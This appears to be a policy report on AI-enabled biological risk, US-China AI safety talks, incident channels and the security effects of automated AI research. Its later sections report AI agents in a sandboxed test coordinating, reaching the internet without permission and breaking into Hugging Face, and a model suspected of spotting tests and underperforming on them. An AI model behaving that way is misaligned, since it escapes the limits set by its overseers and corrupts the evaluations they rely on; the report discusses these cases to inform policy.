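AI might work in a more modest role, reviewing the voluntary declarations that members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) file in several languages. A small UN office collects these declarations but has no power to investigate. AI could translate them, compare them with public sources and point out contradictions for human analysts to check. Any government could run its own system, and none would need new access to laboratories. The results would help members ask one another better questions, but would not verify compliance.

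### The road from Beijing to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held one formal meeting on AI under President Biden, in Geneva in May 2024. In May 2026, President Trump visited Beijing on the first trip to China by an American president since 2017. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI regulation there, and their officials later planned further talks for September.

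Trade negotiators took over most of the coordination, whereas diplomats and science officials had shaped the Geneva round, according to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai that cites Reuters. The analysis called the change practical, because the trade teams already meet often and have a fairly stable relationship, and expected the talks to lean towards trade questions such as export controls.

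On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's New York headquarters. The US proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to the Hungarian news site Infostart's *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026). China's commerce ministry described the talks as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

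Xi came to Washington later that week. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the two governments agreed to establish a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American version replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open its AI work to a country it was ahead of, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

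Bessent gave the fullest public account of the American aims in early November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations. The Russian state outlet Sputnik covered the speech in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Bessent said that the dialogue should protect both countries and prevent misunderstandings, and that either side should be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident. He also expected them to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command.

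Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese summary of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported, but there was no major breakthrough.

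The more specific claims came from Americans after the meeting. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that both leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks includes that agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported. The same day, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. At APEC he had said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

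The Shenzhen meeting therefore kept the talks going without publicly settling how the channel would work. The rivalry between the two countries also continued. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi also held their first joint meeting with Russia's President Vladimir Putin during the trip, but the three agreed only to continue discussing how to reduce nuclear risks.

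### Biology and the ends of the channel

The announced agenda for the US-China AI safety talks does not include biology. In a preview published by The Straits Times as *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the news agency AFP listed AI-assisted bioweapons among the dangers that concern both countries, along with hacking, AI agents that escape control and mass surveillance. But Trump, Xi and Bessent did not mention biology in their reported remarks on the talks, though they spoke of AI risks, serious incidents, model testing and human control.

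Two parts of the agenda could still cover biological risks. Testing a model before release normally includes its abilities in biology, at least in the United States and Britain. A biological attack prepared with AI could also count as an AI incident, depending on how the governments define the term, but they have not published a definition. According to the Greek site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House statement of September gave no starting date for the channel and left open which incidents would justify using it and what each side would disclose.

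Neither government has publicly named the agency that will answer the other's messages. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Bessent's department and He Lifeng's trade team have led the negotiations, but they may not run the channel.

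Specialists who spoke to the American broadcaster VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* mostly had computer incidents in mind. The consultant Paul Triolo suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. AI-enabled bioterrorism would be a deliberate attack, but unlike with a cyberattack, the most useful warning would come weeks or months before anyone was harmed, when there was only a suspicious person and no incident to report.

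If the Chinese company DeepSeek noticed a user, apparently in Ohio, who seemed to be preparing an attack, it would have to tell a Chinese ministry. An official there would have to decide that the case was serious enough to pass on, and a message to the US Treasury would then have to reach the FBI, which could investigate. Triolo thinks both governments first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then need to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He expects the channel would also need technical staff, perhaps from existing AI safety institutions. For biology it would need police and health contacts as well, because a software specialist cannot trace an outbreak or judge whether a laboratory purchase is suspicious.

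### Terrorism as common ground

Terrorism by non-state groups looks like the easiest biological subject for rivals to discuss. Neither China nor the United States would benefit if a cult released a contagious disease, and neither could be sure of keeping it out. An agreement to look for such groups would not require either government to give up a weapon, slow its AI companies or accept that the other was ahead. It would also come close to meeting Lewis's condition that the parties perceive the same threat.

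Police cooperation is another precedent besides Resolution 1540. In Shenzhen, Xi said that Chinese and American cooperation against drug trafficking and telecommunications fraud had produced good results. This is a government's description of its own work, but a warning about a plot would need the same kind of practical contact between police. AI companies also occasionally have cases to pass on. Paxton mentions a Google report about a single user who tried to create a guide to developing a bioweapon.

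But police cooperation can stop for reasons unrelated to crime. In August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, China suspended cooperation with the United States on narcotics and transnational crime. Cooperation on drugs resumed only after the two presidents met in November 2023. If a biological plot had been discovered during those 15 months, the dispute over Taiwan could have hindered a joint response.

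The governments also disagree about who is a terrorist, so it is easier for them to agree to act against terrorists in general than against a particular person or group. China treats the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group, as a continuing terrorist threat, whereas the United States removed it from one of its terrorism lists in 2020 for lack of evidence that it still existed. If China asked the United States for a Uyghur scientist's AI conversations, American officials would have good reason to ask whether the request was about biology.

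Paxton starts from the idea that a state wants biological weapons to serve larger goals, such as security or prestige, so its intentions can change as its rivalries change. This raises a deeper difficulty, because leaders have to guess at one another's intentions from ambiguous signals. The political scientist Robert Jervis showed that they generally assume the worst, and that suspicion in one area spreads to others.

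Paxton then applies this to AI. Prominent Americans, from Senator Ted Cruz to Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, want to preserve the American lead and keep China from sharing in it. Leading figures also warn that the technology has a 10% to 25% chance of ending humanity. China's leaders may see exclusion from such a powerful technology as a threat, whatever assurances come with it. They might then also think worse of American intentions in biology. If they took precautions, Americans could see those as hostile and respond in kind. Political scientists call this spiral a security dilemma.

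Parts of the argument have good support. Trump has said publicly that he does not want to open American AI work to China, and his administration keeps tightening its chip controls. Suspicion has also spread to biology before. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, recalled believing that the United States had kept a secret biological weapons programme after renouncing such weapons in 1969. He said this belief helped him justify his own work.

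It is less certain that AI rivalry would lead to suspicion about biological weapons. Paxton describes what China's leaders might conclude, but he accepts that they may see the rivalry mainly in economic or geopolitical terms. He also doubts that biological weapons are obviously useful to a state, since they are slow and unpredictable. A Chinese planner worried about American AI might worry much more about cyberattacks than about biological weapons.

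Although his argument about state programmes does not show that rivals disagree about terrorists, it suggests that they will find it hard to keep the two subjects apart. If a Chinese military institute used AI to predict what a terrorist might make, so that it could prepare a vaccine, the project could look like weapons research to an American analyst. A similar American project would look just as suspicious in Beijing. Anthropic faced this problem with the scientists in its five biological cases. A company that warned a government about one of that government's own laboratories might be informing the people who had ordered the work.

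A terrorism agreement is therefore most likely to work if it begins with matters that have little to do with defensive research, such as stolen materials, false customer identities and suspects with no link to either government. Joint work on how dangerous pathogens behave is a poor starting point, even though it might teach both sides more.

### What confidence-building measures can do

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. He still sees some value in the dialogue as a confidence-building measure. These measures are voluntary steps, such as hotlines and information exchanges, that lower the risk of misunderstanding between states.

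BWC members have had such measures since the late 1980s. They are supposed to declare their high-security laboratories, defence programmes, vaccine factories and unusual outbreaks each year. Only around half do, and nobody checks the contents. An honest declaration can explain a new building that might otherwise look suspicious on a satellite image. But states can also lie, which may create false confidence. The Soviet Union took part while it was hiding Biopreparat.

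Visits can be more persuasive, but evidence that convinces a visitor may not convince a government that has reasons to believe something else. Alibek changed his mind about the American programme after touring its former sites in December 1991, but he later wrote that others on the Soviet side still wanted the official report to accuse the United States.

A hotline has a similar limitation, because a guilty government can use it to lie. Suppose Chinese officials think there is an even chance that the United States caused a suspicious outbreak. An innocent American government would certainly deny it, and a guilty one would deny it 95% of the time. After the denial, the odds of innocence are:

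odds = 1 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.05

This raises the probability of innocence from 50% to only 51%. Now suppose the Americans also supply laboratory records and early samples, which an innocent government could produce 80% of the time and a guilty one could fake 10% of the time. The odds of innocence become 0.8 ÷ 0.1, or eight to one, a probability of about 89%. The figures are invented, but they show why a channel needs agreed forms of evidence as well as a phone line.

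A government can also decline to answer a call, as China's defence minister did when his American counterpart tried to reach him after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Confidence-building measures work best when both sides want to avoid a crisis and their main problem is a lack of information. They cannot detect a hidden laboratory, compel a government to investigate a suspect or prevent leaders from using an incident for political advantage. Verifying limits on AI development is a separate problem that would involve chips and data centres more than laboratories.

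### What rivals could safely exchange

Triolo thinks the incident channel could remain useful when relations are tense, but that whether it survives will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. The danger of sharing information varies greatly with what the two governments exchange.

| Information | How it would help the other government | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Names and numbers of officials on duty | They know whom to call | Almost nothing |
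| Definitions of an incident and levels of severity | Both sides recognise the same emergency | Each government's priorities |
| General methods for testing models | They can compare their tests | Which abilities the testers examine |
| Biological test results for a named model | They can restrict or monitor it | Which model would help an attacker most |
| A warning about a suspect | They can investigate | Informants, intercepted messages or a dissident's identity |
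| Vaccine stocks and hospital capacity | They can plan mutual aid | Where an attack would do the most harm |

The contacts and definitions would take little effort to set up, and the channel cannot work without them. INHR's proposal for a single national contact point could supply the contacts. For biology, the governments could agree in advance that a credible plot counts as an incident even if nobody has fallen ill yet.

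Testing methods are a reasonable next subject, since Bessent already expects to discuss them. Test results for a particular model are more sensitive between rivals than between allies, because the other government's weapons scientists, if it had any, would learn from them which model to use. The results might also reveal how far ahead the developer was, which the Trump administration does not want to share.

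An agency that warned a rival government about a suspect could withhold how it learned of them and refuse to name anyone that government might persecute. This would leave some plots uninvestigated, but without these safeguards many officials and companies would be unwilling to share anything.

The hardest choice is whether to warn a rival about a newly discovered flaw in safeguards. If a flaw like the one Microsoft found in DNA screening affected Chinese suppliers, American officials might hesitate to warn them, because the warning would reveal a weakness that American suppliers might not yet have fixed. But without a warning, any buyer could exploit the flaw by ordering from China. The United States could fix its own suppliers' software first, then send China the corrected software without the test sequences. A skilled engineer might still work out the flaw from the correction, but American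 suppliers would already have fixed it by then.

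## How self-improving AI affects national security planning

Shared warnings, synthesis screening and talks between rivals all take time, because governments have to notice that an AI model has become dangerous, agree on a response and carry it out. If AI speeds up its own development, they may have less time than they expect. Nobody knows how large the effect will be, so planners have to prepare for anything from a continuation of current trends to a sudden acceleration.

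### How AI research by AI could speed up progress

An AI system that can do research adds to the workforce of the company that runs it, helping to build a better system that does more of the next round of research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) examines where this loop could lead. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and senior figures from OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper estimates that one leading developer's present computing power could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level at research and if it costs about as much to run as it does now, whereas the leading companies employ only thousands of researchers.

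The paper focuses on software because a better program can be used in further research almost immediately, whereas a better chip needs years of manufacturing and construction. It defines an "intelligence explosion" as progress so fast that years' worth of advances happen in months or less.

A larger workforce does not guarantee faster progress, because discoveries become harder once researchers have made the easy ones. Economists measure the net effect as the return to research effort, r, which is roughly the percentage by which AI software becomes more efficient for each 1% increase in research effort. If AI did all the research, progress would gradually slow with r below 1, stay at the same pace with r equal to 1, and accelerate with r above 1.

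Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three branches of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, research would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, so a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. The estimates rest on limited data, and no company has fully automated its AI research.

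### Computing power, slow experiments and judgement

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent 90% of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and only 10% on final training runs. A million automated researchers would be of limited use without enough chips to run their experiments. How serious this limit is depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in a large model, which researchers don't yet know. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone could not produce an explosion in AI capabilities.

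Some experiments also take a long time however many chips a company has. Training a leading model can last three months or more. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore treats the delay before an improvement makes research more productive separately from the strength of the loop. Even a strong loop runs slowly if each round takes months. Companies can shorten the delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody has established how far they can take this.

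Research also requires judgement about which experiments are worth running, which AI researchers call "research taste". The evidence on whether AI has it is mixed. The Institute for Progress describes a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. But people had chosen the problem. A 2026 RAND paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found that no publicly known system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

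A standard formula from computing shows why the parts that AI can't speed up matter so much. If AI makes a share f of the work k times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor S:

S = 1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ k)

If AI makes 80% of research work ten times faster, research overall becomes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did that 80% instantly, the speed-up could not exceed five times, because the remaining 20% would take as long as before. The limit rises only as AI takes over more of that 20%.

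### The evidence so far

AI now writes most of the code at the companies that develop it. At Anthropic, AI's share of the code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026, according to Chan and colleagues. That share alone is a poor measure of the speed of research.

Anthropic's index of research automation is a closer measure. It tracks the share of the company's AI research that its Claude models "lead", meaning they do the work with only high-level human supervision. The share rose from about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the index does not measure how much faster the work goes.

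OpenAI aimed to have automated research "interns" by autumn 2026 and a fully automated research workforce by about 2028, according to Hyperdimensional's February 2026 essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern stage. It defined this as a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6, which OpenAI released that month, still failed some debugging tasks that the company's experienced researchers can complete.

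Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists, tried to work out whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score from the research institute Epoch AI that combines results from many tests. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × gain in research productivity per index point × response of ability to better software > 1

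They put the return to research at about 1 and the response of ability at about 6.5. For AI to accelerate its own progress without growing supplies of people and chips, each additional index point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%, since 1 ÷ 6.5 is about 0.15. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate the actual gain at about 9%. The product is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6, which is below the required 1, so AI was not yet accelerating its own progress in this way. They add that the gain per point seems to be rising.

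The result is very rough. Technical workers in one survey said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported a figure of about four for Claude Mythos Preview. The return to research is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1, which is below the range of 1.2 to 1.9 that Chan and colleagues cite. The two papers are still compatible, because Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's partial automation is enough, while Chan and colleagues mostly ask what would happen after full automation.

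If automation were already greatly speeding up progress, test scores should be rising faster. According to the Institute for Progress, Anthropic's own tests show its Mythos models on a steeper trend, but Epoch's independent measurements showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Commentator Zvi Mowshowitz suggests in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the steeper trend may partly reflect Anthropic catching up with its main rival.

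The newest evidence is OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, a model it launched on 17 November 2026. OpenAI rated the model "High" for AI self-improvement (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026). It is the first model the company has released with that rating. One of the tests behind the rating measures how much a model can shorten the training of a small language model, and Mowshowitz saw a huge jump over earlier models on that test. The rating describes what the model can do in tests, so it doesn't establish that OpenAI's research has become faster.

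Forecasts of AI progress differ by years, so a security agency cannot build a plan around any one date. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, judging by the title of its November 2026 update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites. Some tentative extrapolations in Chan and colleagues' paper suggest that by mid-2028 AI will complete research projects that take people months. In a simple model from METR, AI automates more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

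### Threat assessments that expire

A threat assessment describes what hostile actors could do at the time of writing. Agencies can often use the same one for years, because organisations and weapons usually change slowly. An assessment of what AI can do for an attacker goes out of date much sooner.

Researchers often measure AI's progress by the length of the tasks it can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. In software engineering this length has been doubling about every seven months, according to the Institute for Progress. Anthropic, citing METR, put the recent figure at roughly four months in a June 2026 report quoted in Live Trading News' *AI Is Now Building AI and Quantum Systems*. With a doubling time of D months, the growth G over a review cycle of T months is:

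G = 2^(T ÷ D)

| Time between reviews | Growth if the doubling time is seven months | Growth if it is four months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| 24 months | 11-fold | 64-fold |
| 48 months | 116-fold | 4,096-fold |

An agency that revises its assessment every two years could therefore be describing models that handle tasks only one-eleventh or one-sixty-fourth as long as current models can. The last row covers the four years that the new American policy on DNA screening allows between reviews. The trend may not continue for that long, and the larger numbers in the table are less reliable.

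These doubling times come from software tasks, not biology. A model that can do 64 times as much programming unaided does not make a biological attack 64 times as likely, or give a novice 64 times as much help. The forecasters surveyed after the 2025 laboratory trial expected novices' success with AI to rise only slowly. An agency can therefore use the table to decide how soon to reassess the risk, but not to predict what the reassessment will show.

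An assessment would stay useful longer if analysts tied it to what AI models can do as well as to a date. They could record which models they considered, what those models failed to do, and which new result would change the conclusion. An official reading it 18 months later could then check whether that result has appeared.

### Less time to act on a warning

Warning time is the time between the first sign of a dangerous capability and the moment hostile actors can use it. A company can restrict a dangerous capability in its own model, but not in a comparable open-weight model that someone else publishes, so warning time often depends on how soon such a model appears. Epoch estimated in May 2026 that open models lag the best closed ones by about four months.

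During the lag, a government has to detect the new ability, decide what to do and deploy a safeguard. The time it has to spare, M, is:

M = lag − (time to detect + time to decide + time to deploy)

Suppose each of the three steps takes a month, which is quick for a government. With a lag of four months, the safeguard is in place one month before it is needed. The table shows what happens if progress doubles in speed but the government doesn't speed up.

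| | Today's speed | All developers twice as fast | Only the leading company twice as fast, after six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag before an open-weight model catches up | 4 months | 2 months | 10 months |
| Detect, decide and deploy | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Time to spare | 1 month | −1 month | 7 months |

If every developer speeds up, the open-weight model arrives a month before the safeguard. But if only the leading company speeds up, its rivals fall further behind each month and governments gain time. Automated research could have either effect. A company that keeps its best research system to itself will pull ahead. If it sells access, other developers can keep up by using the system in their own research or by training their models on its answers, which is called distillation.

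The lag is also an average across general abilities, and the lag in biology could be longer or shorter. An attacker may face no lag if they can get access to the closed model through a reseller like the one Anthropic discovered, or through a thief who has copied the model's parameters.

Even at today's speed, many public measures take longer than four months. The 2025 laboratory trial and the American policy on DNA screening both did. A government can restrict access to a model within weeks, but it cannot build a vaccine factory that quickly, so it has to put its slower defences in place before any warning arrives.

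### Models in use before governments test them

A company's staff may use a model for weeks or months before its release, which governments usually think of as the moment when its risks begin. OpenAI was already working with GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, when it said it could not rule out that the model had a critical level of ability in cyberattacks. At that point, it planned to ask government agencies to test the model before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The release began on 3 September.

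Automated research makes the period before a government tests a model more important, because a company has a strong reason to use its best system immediately to develop the next one. By the time the government tests a model, it may have already helped build its successor. OpenAI said that other models had a significant role in supervising Astra's training, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

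Internal use can also do harm directly. In July 2026 OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents hacking tests that each was supposed to complete in isolation. The agents found a way to exchange messages, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents' model had not been released, so tests timed to its release would have come too late. Sarma and colleagues warn that AI research agents have an insider's access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, so anyone who compromised one could subtly influence the systems it helps to develop.

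The biological risk is narrower while a model remains inside a company, because terrorist groups cannot open an account. The risk then comes mainly from employees and people who steal the model. Companies keep versions without safeguards to use in testing, and a person with scientific training who had access to one would resemble the FBI's suspect in the anthrax letters case more than the novices in the laboratory trial.

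Existing laws only partly cover AI companies' internal use of their models. According to the Institute for Progress, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require companies to publish safety frameworks that also apply to internal models, but not to disclose anything specific to automated research. Neither law would have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require confidential reports on catastrophic risks from internal use and notice of serious incidents within 72 hours.

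Testing a model when internal use begins would also give governments more time. If a company's staff use a model for two months before its release, and an open-weight equivalent appears four months after the release, an agency that tests on the first day of internal use has six months to act instead of four. The agency would have to test again before release, because companies keep changing their models. It would also need a secure way to handle a model that the company regards as its most valuable secret.

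### Not knowing which ability will jump next

AI abilities do not all improve at the same rate. Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand software weaknesses in networks that people had believed to be highly secure, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The Institute for Progress worries that automated research could bring jumps of that size every week or even every day, and not necessarily in hacking.

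Developers also have trouble measuring their own models' capabilities. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that it was becoming harder to tell exactly how capable a model is, Kumari reported in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*. A model may outperform people at some tasks while testers struggle to judge it at others.

In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI calls Astra the best model in the world for scientists and reports a record score on a test that includes interpreting real biological data. Mowshowitz's summary of the safety report describes less consistent results on dangerous biological ability. OpenAI's general tests showed a slight decline from the previous model, while its most demanding tests showed a small improvement. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements, and SecureBio found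 both gains and losses.

Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and did worse on them than it could have. That would be a serious problem for any agency that relies on such tests, but he infers it from the pattern of results, which could also arise if the evaluators measured different abilities. Either way, a health ministry that read all the results would not know whether the biological risk had risen.

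Cunningham and colleagues expect automated research to help most where a computer can easily check an answer, as in programming and much of mathematics. Progress there might be very fast without spreading to other fields. A biological experiment can take weeks and give an ambiguous result, whereas a program runs or fails within seconds. On this reasoning, the next jump in AI capability is more likely to come in hacking than in practical biology. Planners cannot be sure, because a model that gets better at writing software may also get better at running biological design tools.

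### Whether attack outruns defence

The Institute for Progress is most concerned about fields it calls "offense-dominant", where nobody can develop or deploy a defence in time to meet a new threat. It thinks biology may be one of them. If automated research speeds up advances in biology, defenders will have even less time.

Chan and colleagues explain why biology might differ from computer security. A company can use AI to find and repair flaws in its software, so defence can speed up along with attack. AI can also help design both viruses and vaccines. But a virus copies itself and spreads on its own, whereas somebody has to make a vaccine, transport it and give it to each person separately.

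Suppose, for illustration, that a new threat and its countermeasure each take 12 months to develop, and that AI makes the computer work three times faster but does not speed up the physical work.

| | Computer work | Physical work | Total today | Total with faster computer work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 9 months | 3 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Countermeasure | 3 months | 9 months | 12 months | 10 months |

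Today the threat and the countermeasure would be ready at the same time. If the computer work were faster, the threat would be ready four months before the countermeasure.

The result depends on how much of each side's work is physical. An attacker also has to obtain materials, work in a laboratory and produce something that survives outside it, and better software does not make cells grow faster. If the attacker had nine months of physical work and the defender only three, the defender would finish first instead. Aum Shinrikyo's failed anthrax attack and the low success rates in the laboratory trial suggest that physical work is a large part of the attacker's task. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even AI far more capable than people might not greatly accelerate technology in general, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

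Defensive research, from vaccine design to screening software, also benefits from faster AI. Defenders can use AI openly, with large laboratories and public money, while an attacker has to work in secret with whatever help they can find.

This counter-case gives strong reason to doubt that faster AI research would soon produce a wave of biological attacks. It is a weaker reason to do nothing, because an attacker needs to complete the physical work only once and on a small scale, while a defender may have to protect millions of people. But defenders can do much of their physical work before anyone knows what the threat will be, by building factories, stockpiling masks and setting up clinical trials. The table leaves out this advance work. If its defender had already completed six of the nine months of physical work, the countermeasure would be ready in four months, two months before the threat.

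### Planning without a date

An agency that cannot predict when a change will come can still decide in advance how to respond. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to write guidelines with "if-then" commitments, under which a model that reaches a certain level of ability or risk triggers a specific safeguard or a decision about its release. Governments and companies would debate the response while they still had time, and later would only have to establish whether a model had met the trigger.

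OpenAI already uses triggers of this kind. Before it released GPT-6 Astra, the company explained that a model meets its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. In August, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, so it paused any work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged the evidence and chose the response, so a government that wants to rely on such a system needs a way to check each step.

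For biology, GovAI's threshold for laboratory coaching could serve as a trigger, but testing it properly requires a long randomised trial. An open-weight model might have the same ability by the time the results appeared, so a government could use two levels of evidence. A quick test by two independent institutes could trigger steps that are easy to reverse, such as limiting certain biological help to verified users. The government would then use the results of the slower trial to decide whether to keep the limits or take more expensive measures. Since models may detect that they are being tested, the triggers should also include other evidence, such as reports of misuse and what a company's own scientists can do with the model.

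Some triggers should be based on the speed of AI research instead of biology. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how much of their research is done by AI and how quickly their software is becoming more efficient. If those figures rose sharply, an agency could start reviewing its assessments every three months instead of every year, before anyone had found a new danger.

More frequent full reviews would take up more of scarce specialists' time, and people who have to write one every few months may start copying the last one. A small team could instead run a fixed set of tests on each major model and order a full review only when the results changed. Repeating the same tests would let the team compare models over time, although it would have to add new tests as models passed the old ones.

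Other measures are worth taking whatever happens to AI research. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the Institute for Progress report, recommend policies that cost little or bring clear benefits even if automated research and its dangers prove unlikely. Let p be the probability of a sudden acceleration, F a measure's benefit if one occurs, S its benefit if none does, and K its cost. The measure is worthwhile if:

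pF + (1 − p)S > K

Experts disagree widely about p, but if S and F are both greater than K, the measure is worthwhile whatever p is. Disease surveillance and adaptable vaccine production may well meet this condition, because they also help in natural outbreaks. Adding staff to CAISI may meet it too, because governments will need to understand AI models even if progress slows. The Institute for Progress recommends that CAISI have 184 people and at least $84 million a year.

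Some measures fail the test because they are worthwhile only if AI progress suddenly accelerates. Keeping all advanced biological assistance behind strict identity checks, for example, would hinder much useful research if the danger never came. A government can still prepare such a measure cheaply by drafting the legal powers, agreeing on the procedure with companies and rehearsing it. Chan and colleagues suggest emergency plans and war games for this purpose. A rehearsal would also show how long officials take to detect, decide and deploy, which they need to know to judge whether four months is enough.

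## Competing plans for governing automated AI research

Several groups want to change the speed of AI development or control who benefits from it, whereas an agency that rehearses its response to a dangerous new model takes that speed as given. Some AI researchers and executives propose pacing, or deliberately limiting automated research so that safeguards can keep up. One strategy paper predicts that rival states will hold each other back by threatening sabotage. Many American policymakers want to extend their country's lead over China. The White House has settled for voluntary promises from six companies. These plans overlap, and several people support more than one.

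Bioterrorism is a secondary concern in all four plans, which mostly respond to hacking, loss of control over AI and great-power rivalry. The plans can influence how much help later models give an attacker, but they do almost nothing about open-weight models already published, because nobody can recall a copy that a terrorist has downloaded.

### Three versions of pacing

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it within a day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but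 they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The Institute for Progress points out that the statement does not specifically justify its claims that full automation is close and dangerous, and that its request could cover many policies.

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should start slowing down now. He pointed to AI's growing role in building its successors and to the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He worries that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He believes an extra year or two would let researchers learn enough from current models to greatly reduce the danger.

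Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments because competition law restricts such agreements. Third, democratic governments would seek an arrangement with authoritarian ones. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined possible legislation, including a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

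The Institute for Progress proposes the most conditional plan. CAISI would first work with companies to define which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one of these thresholds, the government would encourage it to move researchers and computing power to other work, such as making AI safer, strengthening society's defences or bringing existing AI to more users. Progress could still be much faster than it is today. The Institute thinks current evidence justifies preparing the plan but not triggering it.

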